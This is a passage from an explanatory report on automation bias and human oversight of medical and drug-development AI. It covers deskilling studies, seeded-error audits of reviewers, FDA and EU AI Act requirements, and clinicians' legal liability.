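An earlier experiment with professional pilots had less clear results. Telling the pilots that they were accountable made no reliable difference, but those who *felt* more accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

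The inequality for checking suggests that accountability could work by making clinicians feel more of the patient's loss. In the earlier example, a check took 3 units of effort and prevented an average loss of 4 units to the patient. The clinician felt only half of that loss, so the check was worth 2 units to them and they skipped it. If accountability raised that share to 80%, the check would be worth 3.2 units and the clinician would do it.

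Holding clinicians accountable works only if they have time to check the outputs. A clinician who has 60 minutes to sign off 40 outputs, and needs three minutes to check each one, can check only 20, however accountable they feel. Making them responsible for all 40 mainly determines who is blamed for an error in the other 20.

Several recent commentaries object to the burden that clinical AI places on clinicians. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (2026), which concerns software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, points out that clinicians may have to answer for text they didn't fully write and for omissions that are hard to see. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability* (2026) proposes that clinicians have a finite "verification budget", and describes the growing burden of checking as a "moral crumple zone". The phrase compares a person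 who absorbs the blame for a system's failure to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the management professor Christopher Myers calls the burden that assistive AI places on physicians "almost superhuman".

Fear of blame can even encourage over-reliance. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it means extra documentation, and legal liability if the AI is right.

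Suppose an AI recommends a biopsy, and the doctor would face 100 units of blame for wrongly overriding it but only 20 for wrongly following it. Overriding it is then safer for the doctor only if the AI is more than 83% likely to be wrong. If a delayed cancer diagnosis is three times as bad for the patient as a needless biopsy, the patient's threshold is 75%. A doctor who is 80% sure that the AI is wrong would therefore have reason to follow it, even though overriding it would be better for the patient. A hospital could narrow the gap between the two thresholds by examining wrongly accepted advice as closely as wrongly rejected advice, and by making acceptance and rejection equally easy to document.

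### Why vigilance is a weak safeguard

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to be the safeguard for clinical AI. They recommend design strategies to make clinicians' vigilance more effective. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, also questions whether people will review AI output effectively and consistently. Raj Ratwani, a patient-safety researcher, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* that having a human in the loop isn't always a safeguard.

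A German experiment gives this argument some support. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

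The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and when asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed. The AI was wrong in all of the last ten cases, so participants must have overruled it quite often to get 58% right. But when the AI was unreliable, they did worse with it than alone.

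Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't protect them. In the last ten cases they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in their own first answers fell during the experiment, although those answers were no less accurate. They may have blamed themselves for disagreeing with a system they believed to be 96% accurate. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because each group had 24 people and the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the pictures in the last ten cases.

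Anyone who knew the right answers would have spotted the decline quickly. The system made four errors in its second set of ten cases, and a system that is 96% accurate has only about a one in 2,300 chance of making four or more. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, may be better placed than individual physicians to detect a malfunction.

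Clinicians can still do useful checks if they have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene, according to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who received the false sepsis alert, had the knowledge but lacked the authority to challenge it.

The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that providers are poorly prepared to oversee AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants hospitals to give providers clear, limited roles, supported by training and continuous monitoring. For example, a hospital could ask a radiologist to judge each mark on a scan, while a separate team watches for a fall in the software's overall accuracy.

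### Does working with AI erode skill?

Deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task after relying on a machine for it, would make all of these checks less effective. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and clinicians check every output and catch 80% of the errors, 1% of patients get a wrong result. If the clinicians' skill declines and they catch only 60%, the figure doubles to 2%.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. After that, the AI was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

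Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the AI caused the fall in detection, because other things changed too. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their total number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. The new patients may also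 have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, since the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

The results from days *with* AI also suggest that something besides a decline in unaided skill affected detection. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. If only unaided skill had declined, one would expect detection with AI to exceed the original level, because AI raised the rate by about 8 points in a pooled analysis of randomised trials. Detection would fall on both kinds of day if patients were at lower risk, or if doctors were more tired or had become less attentive whether the AI was on or off.

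Much of the fall came from one centre, where detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. Without that centre, the overall fall would be about 4.5 points and could be due to chance. Excluding the worst result is an unfair test, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at centres with high starting rates could be regression to the mean, where unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

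Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A missed polyp is just as bad for the patient either way, but a changed habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

#### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens when endoscopists lose access to AI. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

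| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group improved significantly while using AI. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. However, the data are compatible with a moderate loss of about five points in the experienced group. The inexperienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling.

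The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any dependence on it would have been at its strongest. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is removed. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish doctors were missing mainly small adenomas, as the steady number of advanced ones suggests, the Norwegian measure would not have shown the same change.

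Okumura and colleagues in Japan followed endoscopists for three years and found that their performance did not decline in colonoscopies done without AI. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that doctors with high detection rates improved even without AI, while those with low rates stayed about the same. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

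*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) interprets the Japanese data less favourably. It points out that doctors found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate in examinations without AI as in those with it, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Distraction could plausibly explain some missed adenomas, but it explains the difference in invasive cancers less convincingly, because these are usually hard to overlook. Differences between the patients may have contributed to the result, even though the groups were well matched on the factors the researchers measured.

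Deskilling is therefore a reasonable concern, but there is no reliable estimate of its size. Sánchez grades the Polish result as only a signal.

### Practice without AI

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. They argue that some loss of practice is acceptable if doctors use the attention they save for something more valuable, such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel, but that it becomes unsafe when nobody can take over if the AI fails or gives misleading output.

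When a doctor switches off a useful AI, some patients lose its benefit. If the AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points and a doctor does 50 of 1,000 colonoscopies a year without it, about four patients will leave with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Recorded procedures with known findings would give the doctor similar practice in spotting polyps at no risk to patients, but no practice in steering the instrument.

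An audit would also need far more cases than one doctor can supply. A hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. It could compare whole departments over time, or give each doctor a standard set of recorded cases with many more polyps than they see in ordinary work. No one knows how often doctors need such practice, and van de Sande's group cite no trial of it.

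### Supervising trainees

Trainees face a different risk, because they may never learn a skill that the AI supplies. In the same exchange of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend formal tests of competence and periodic sessions without AI for trainee endoscopists.

One study suggests that training with AI can help doctors when they later work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 examinations without AI, those trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the difference.

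A trainee who always sees AI marks on suspected polyps could learn to recognize polyps or learn to wait for the marks. A supervisor could find out which by asking the trainee to point out anything suspicious before the marks appear. The supervisor should also judge some cases without seeing the AI's output, since otherwise both may accept the same AI error.

The same reasoning applies to new drug safety staff. A company could have them code some reports from scratch, with an experienced colleague reviewing the results, even if software could code those reports faster.

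### Protected time and second readers

With an extra hour protected for review, the clinician who had 60 minutes for 40 outputs could check them all without interruption. At the earlier example's error rate of 5%, the clinician would stop another 0.8 errors on average. At 1%, the gain would be 0.16 errors, or about one for every six extra hours of staff time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors would do.

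A second reader costs even more and may add little. In the experiment where Skitka and colleagues taught people about automation bias, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the automation didn't report.

Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and the first reviewer accepts 15 of them. A second reviewer who works independently and also accepts 30% of wrong outputs would let about five of the 15 through. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the output, and so accepts 80% of wrong outputs, 12 would get through. At three minutes per output, the second review takes 50 hours in either case. If nine of the 15 errors are among the 200 riskiest outputs, an independent second reviewer could check only those outputs in ten hours and catch about six errors.

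Breast screening provides good evidence for this kind of targeting. In the MASAI trial, the AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every mammogram. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. Part of the benefit came from the AI, so the result doesn't show that fewer second readings would be safe without it.

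### Why agreement with the AI proves so little

A hospital can look for over-reliance by measuring how often its staff agree with the AI, but the measure is informative only for cases in which the hospital knows the AI was wrong. If the AI is right in 99% of all cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time and a reviewer who never looks agrees 100% of the time, so the overall agreement rate barely distinguishes them.

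One way to find those cases is a blind re-read, in which someone judges a sample of past cases without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. If an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 500 would contain about five. If the original reviewers had accepted two of those five, the true rate at which they accept AI errors could be from about 5% to 85%.

The re-reader will also make mistakes. If they are wrong in 2% of cases, they will wrongly contradict the AI about ten times in the sample, twice as often as the AI errs. A panel would have to settle the disagreements, using later test results if possible.

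A seeded error, which is a known wrong output placed among real ones to test whether reviewers catch it, gives the hospital more information for less work. If reviewers accept a share *a* of *n* seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

With 60 seeded errors and 30% of them accepted, the margin is about 12 percentage points either way.

| Method | Cases to read | Wrong outputs among them | Accepted | 95% range |
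|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-read | 500 | About 5 | 2 | 5% to 85% |
| Blind re-read | 6,000 | About 60 | 18 | 18% to 42% |
| Seeded errors | 60 | 60 | 18 | 18% to 42% |
| Seeded errors | 240 | 240 | 72 | 24% to 36% |

Sixty seeded errors are enough to show that a department has a serious problem, but split among 12 reviewers they come to five each, too few to rank individuals. Sixty is also too few to test a remedy reliably. If training halved the share of seeded errors that reviewers accept, from 30% to 15%, comparing 60 errors before training with 60 after would detect the improvement only about half the time.

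The re-read of 500 outputs can still measure how often reviewers reject correct ones. About 495 of the 500 are correct, so if reviewers rejected 2% of those, the hospital would know that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. The hospital needs this rate as well as the share of seeded errors caught, because reviewers can catch more seeded errors by rejecting everything that looks unusual.

The hospital should also compare the accuracy of staff using the AI with that of staff alone and the AI alone. Schlicker's group propose two possible standards for successful oversight: people with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the clinician with the AI was right in 918. This meets the lower standard, because the clinician alone was right in 840, but not the higher one, because the AI alone was right in 950.

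### Making seeded errors realistic and safe

Airport security has long used a version of this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and soon notifies the screener that the image was a test. Evans and colleagues showed that seeding is feasible in medicine by slipping 100 old mammograms into ordinary screening work.

The result of a seeded-error test depends on which errors the hospital plants. If they are absurd, reviewers will catch them easily and the hospital will overestimate how careful its reviewers are. It should take the errors from the AI's real mistakes where it can, and include missing warnings as well as false ones. If 1% of outputs are already wrong, adding sixty errors to 10,000 outputs raises the error rate to only about 1.6%. Adding several hundred could make reviewers noticeably more alert. The test would then understate how many errors they normally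 accept, although patients might benefit from the extra alertness.

If a seeded error reached a patient, the hospital would have caused it. If each seeded error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a patient, there is a 6% chance that at least one of 60 will. The hospital therefore shouldn't depend on someone remembering to remove them. It can use fictitious patients or old cases, and have the software block any order, letter or diagnosis that results. It should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer signs off, and an independent person should hold the list of seeded errors in case the block fails.

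This suits tasks with a delay between review and action, such as reading screening mammograms. Tasks such as choosing a drug dose at the bedside or responding to live marks during a colonoscopy need a simulator instead, because the clinician may act within seconds and a false mark could lead to an unnecessary procedure.

Drug companies would need similar barriers. A fictitious report of liver failure must not reach the regulator or the database analysts search for safety signals. If a manufacturer adds defective vials to test the people who review an automated inspection, it has to mark the vials permanently, then remove and count every one before releasing the batch.

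Staff should know that the tests exist but not when they will occur. If managers punish every missed error, reviewers may start rejecting good advice to protect themselves, just as fear of blame might lead the endocrinologist to accept bad advice.

### Override logs and incident reports

An override log records when staff reject the AI's advice and, ideally, why. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. Reviewers override 80 outputs, and experts find that 60 of those overrides were right. Checking the log this way identifies the 20 mistaken overrides but not the 40 errors that reviewers accepted.

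Logs are more useful for spotting changes. If overrides fall from 80 to 20 a month while the AI and the patients stay the same, staff may have stopped checking. A sudden rise could mean the AI has begun to fail, which individual users might not recognise, as the heart-sound experiment showed. Approval times can also give a warning. A reviewer who approves an output in five seconds can't have done a three-minute check, though an experienced reviewer may have good reason to skip it for an easy case.

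Incident reports can explain how an error happened. The report of the diltiazem case revealed that the nurse had noticed the conflict but trusted the screen. Counting how often advice was accepted could not have revealed this. But staff can report only errors that someone noticed, and they often don't report those. The health workers in the Nigerian study, for example, rarely reported the LLM's errors.

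A hospital therefore can't take a low number of reports as evidence that its staff are relying on the AI appropriately. It can model new seeded errors on the reports it does get.

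## What do regulators and courts require?

Most rules in force for medical AI require only that a person be able to check the output, or that a person make the final decision. The few documents that address how well people check it are drafts or voluntary principles, so a hospital that tests its reviewers with deliberately planted errors usually does so by choice.

### When the FDA leaves decision support alone

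American law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which puts it under the FDA's oversight. In 2016 Congress exempted some CDS in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
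- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results, clinical guidelines or published studies.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the condition about images and signals, AI that analyzes mammograms, colonoscopy video or heart tracings remains a medical device. The condition about independent review is in effect a rule against over-reliance, although Congress didn't use the term "automation bias".

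The FDA does not examine exempt software before hospitals use it, so the clinician's review is one of the main protections against its mistakes. The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The students in Lyell's study were using similar software when they missed dangerous drugs more often because no alert appeared.

### What changed in January 2026

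On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, then reissued the new version on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

The most important change is that the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer when only one option is medically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. The law firm Covington points out that this seemed to force developers to list several options even when only one was appropriate.

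*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by another law firm, Cooley, describes this as allowing single-answer software to be exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger's reading is more accurate: the software still fails the test, but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. The agency could reverse that choice without Congress.

The guidance leaves the limits of this tolerance unclear. The FDA would tolerate software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It would also tolerate software that predicts death within 90 days of a lung transplant. The cutoff is presumably between 24 hours and 90 days. Covington notes that the FDA does not define "time critical" or "clinically appropriate".

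Software can also be wrong about whether only one option is appropriate. If it mistakenly rules out every diagnosis but one, it will present that diagnosis without alternatives. But the old preference for lists was not clearly safer, since the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment seemed to follow wrong advice more often when it came as a ranked list.

The FDA also now treats automation bias as part of whether a clinician can independently review the software's advice. In 2022, it discussed the bias when asking whether software supports or replaces the clinician's judgement. The agency considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent review test because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review, so the FDA still regulates sepsis and stroke alarms as medical devices. The 2022 guidance also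 kept urgent software under regulation, so the reasoning has changed more than the outcome.

### The dispute over the FDA's evidence

The FDA's guidance states without qualification that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Cooley objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single aeronautics paper, Mary Cummings's *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, written in 2004 before smartphones were widespread. Cooley also objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work.

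The FDA cites weak evidence in its footnote, but it could have cited much better evidence that automation bias exists, including controlled experiments with clinicians. The objection is stronger against the FDA's point about urgency, since the pathologists in Rosbach's study did not abandon correct judgements more often under a countdown.

However, the FDA's rule doesn't depend on that psychological claim. Congress made the doctor's ability to independently review the basis for the advice a condition of the exemption, and a doctor with 30 seconds to decide can't complete a three-minute review, with or without a bias.

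The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, underlying data and test results. It also recommends that the software show relevant patient information and flag missing data. A serious objection is that clinicians may never carry out the review that this information makes possible.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It qualifies for the exemption partly because the doctor can read the full study reports and see which studies best match the patient. In another example, a program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it remains a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the best matches. The programs differ in what the doctor can read, but a doctor who reads nothing is equally exposed to a wrong ranking from either one.

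If a recommendation rests on five studies that each take ten minutes to read, a full review would take 50 minutes, longer than most appointments. The FDA asks developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload, which should help. But much of the information it recommends providing describes the software in general. A doctor could learn from it that nobody has tested the tool on pregnant patients, but could rarely learn that a particular recommendation is wrong.

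The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it does not ask how often clinicians reject wrong advice. However, the legal test is what the developer *intends* the software to make possible, and requiring trials would defeat much of the purpose of an exemption. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are concerned about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated.

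### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its provision on human oversight (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes medical devices that use AI and need an independent body's assessment before sale.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system.

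The Act gives other duties to the deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties poorly matches the causes of automation bias. The provider must make the people overseeing the system aware of the bias, but the deployer controls their workload, training and working conditions. For example, only the hospital can give more time to a clinician who has 60 minutes to check 40 outputs.

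The deployer's duty may also matter more in cases like that of Melissa Beebe, a nurse who believed an alert was wrong but lacked the authority to override it.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty as a requirement to display a notice. Warnings have had mixed results in experiments, so a notice alone may do little. Laux and Ruschemeier want the provision to require measures that make the bias less likely. The opening requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system supports their reading, but the words "remain aware" suggest a weaker duty.

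Enforcement will be hard under either reading. A regulator can't infer a bias from one accepted error, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. The second problem is smaller in medicine, where a biopsy or a later scan often shows what the right answer was. Hospitals could also test for bias with seeded errors, but Article 14 doesn't require them to.

Article 14 could also encourage the opposite mistake, rejecting correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider might try to comply by making users doubt the system, and that the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences. The Act doesn't name this mistake, although it caused most of the avoidable errors in the earlier example of 1,000 cases.

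#### The dates that now apply

None of these oversight duties applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards that companies need were late. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
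| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The trade association MedTech Europe had wanted the EU to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements through existing medical device laws (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Machinery makers won a similar arrangement, but device makers did not.

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit some of the EU AI Act's requirements because product law already protects people equally well. The Commission can limit Article 14, which covers human oversight. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use but doesn't mention automation bias, so the Commission would have to decide whether that general duty is equivalent to Article 14.

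Older systems may also be exempt. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. According to Cooley, the exception covers the whole model line. A private hospital could therefore buy a new copy of an old, unchanged product in 2029 without Article 14 applying.

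The Omnibus also weakened a duty that has applied since February 2025. Organisations that provide or use AI had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They must now take measures to help staff develop it, but they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Rating the risk of AI in drug development

The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so much of drug discovery falls outside it. The most detailed proposal for later stages is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which was still a draft in February 2026 (Davies, 2026, *The FDA*).

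The draft covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it, called the context of use. It then rates the risk by how much the model influences the answer compared with other evidence, and by how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is reliable.

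The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequences of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, AI checks whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

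The vial example may understate how much the manufacturer relies on the AI. Suppose 0.5% of the vials in a batch are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20 of them. The sample has a 90% chance of containing no underfilled vials. Sampling would quickly reveal a machine that underfills every vial, but the AI is still the main safeguard against occasional faults.

Automation bias creates a similar problem when the other evidence is a person's opinion. Suppose the company in the first example has a doctor approve each decision to send a participant home, and the model wrongly classes ten of 1,000 participants as safe. A doctor who catches eight of those errors sends two at-risk participants home, while one who catches three sends seven home. The model's influence appears equally reduced in both cases, but the second doctor has mostly deferred to it.

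In its draft guidance, the FDA wants companies to evaluate how well the human-AI team performs, not just the model, if the context of use includes a human in the loop. This evidence is only partial, because a team can score well without any useful oversight. In the AIM-MASH validation study, pathologists with the AI scored almost the same as the AI alone. To learn whether reviewers catch mistakes, a company would have to count how many wrong outputs they correct.

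The draft also has large gaps. It excludes drug discovery, and it excludes AI used for internal work, such as drafting an application, if that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. In pharmacovigilance, companies generally keep the relevant documents themselves and show them to the FDA on request, for example at an inspection, so the FDA might not learn of a weakness in a company's human review until an inspector asks about it.

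In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten short principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for assessments of "the complete system including human-AI interactions". Those interactions include people accepting wrong output, but the principles set no test or pass mark and don't bind companies. EMA is also preparing guidance on AI in clinical development and pharmacovigilance, according to its notes from a meeting with industry (EMA, 2026).

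### Monitoring the operator under draft Annex 22

Annex 22, the EU's proposed rules for AI in drug manufacturing, comes closest to requiring companies to test the human reviewer. The draft, published in July 2025, covers cases in which a company tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision. The company would then have to monitor the operator's training and how consistently they perform, as it would for any other manual process.

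This approach is sensible because the operator's review replaces some of the evidence that would otherwise come from testing the model. It should also be practical, since manufacturers already use sets with known defects to test people who inspect vials by eye, and they could test people who review an AI's decisions the same way. By contrast, the FDA ordered Purolea to have its quality unit review and clear AI-generated documents, but didn't require it to measure how well the reviewer performs. The draft's weakness is that it links monitoring to reduced testing of the model, so a company that tested its model fully might not have to monitor the operator, even though the remaining errors can be harder to catch when a model is highly accurate.

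The final text may differ from the draft. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft barred generative AI, including LLMs, from critical manufacturing uses, and that EMA is reconsidering this after the public consultation. EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft and held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss possible safeguards. In February, it expected to publish a final version by the end of the year. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, reported in August that there was still no final version.

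The operator clause would matter more if LLMs were allowed. An inspector can check a vial's fill level against a clear standard, but a reviewer would find it much harder to notice that a fluent investigation report omits the true cause of contamination.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Courts have decided few cases about clinicians who relied on AI, so lawyers mostly reason from ordinary malpractice law. In the United States, a patient usually has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, and that this caused harm. Clinicians generally cannot defend themselves by blaming the software.

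Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analyzed the possible scenarios in a 2019 *JAMA* article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. The table shows the likely legal outcome when a patient is harmed.

| The AI recommends | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, correctly | No harm | Harm, and probably liability |
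| Standard care, wrongly for this patient | Harm, but probably no liability | No harm |
| Unusual care, correctly | No harm | Harm, but probably no liability |
| Unusual care, wrongly | Harm, and probably liability | No harm |

Liability in this table depends on whether the clinician gave standard care, not on whether they checked the AI's advice. A doctor who accepts a recommendation for standard treatment without thinking would probably not be liable, even if the treatment is wrong for the patient, and neither would one who rejects unusual but correct advice. Price and his colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI was to confirm decisions that doctors would have made anyway. That could change if following AI advice becomes part of standard care.

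*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults acted as mock jurors and judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

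Michael Bernstein's group asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 73% did when an AI had detected the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. Results were similar in the lung-cancer case.

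Radiologists who expect such judgements have a reason to accept an AI's flag even when they think it is false, as did the endocrinologist who feared overriding a thyroid warning. When Bernstein's group told participants how often the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. The effect in the lung-cancer case was smaller and could have been due to chance. A hospital that measures its AI's error rate could therefore help its doctors defend a reasonable override.

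These experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. Participants read short summaries and decided alone, whereas jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Bernstein's scenarios also covered only missed disease, so they can't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery.

Patients can also sue the hospital, for example if it chose or supervised the software badly, or the developer if it sold a defective product. Developers often reply that a clinician made the final decision, which can help them shift blame even when the clinician had little chance of catching the error. In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product. For products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but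 not that the developer was careless.

### A clinician's decision before an insurer refuses care

Several American states now require health insurers to have a clinician make any decision to refuse care on medical grounds. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically.

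Arizona's HB 2175 requires more of the reviewer. The insurer's medical director must personally review a denial, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas's SB 815 prohibits automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". If regulators interpret "partly" strictly, insurers would have trouble using software that recommends denials for doctors to approve.

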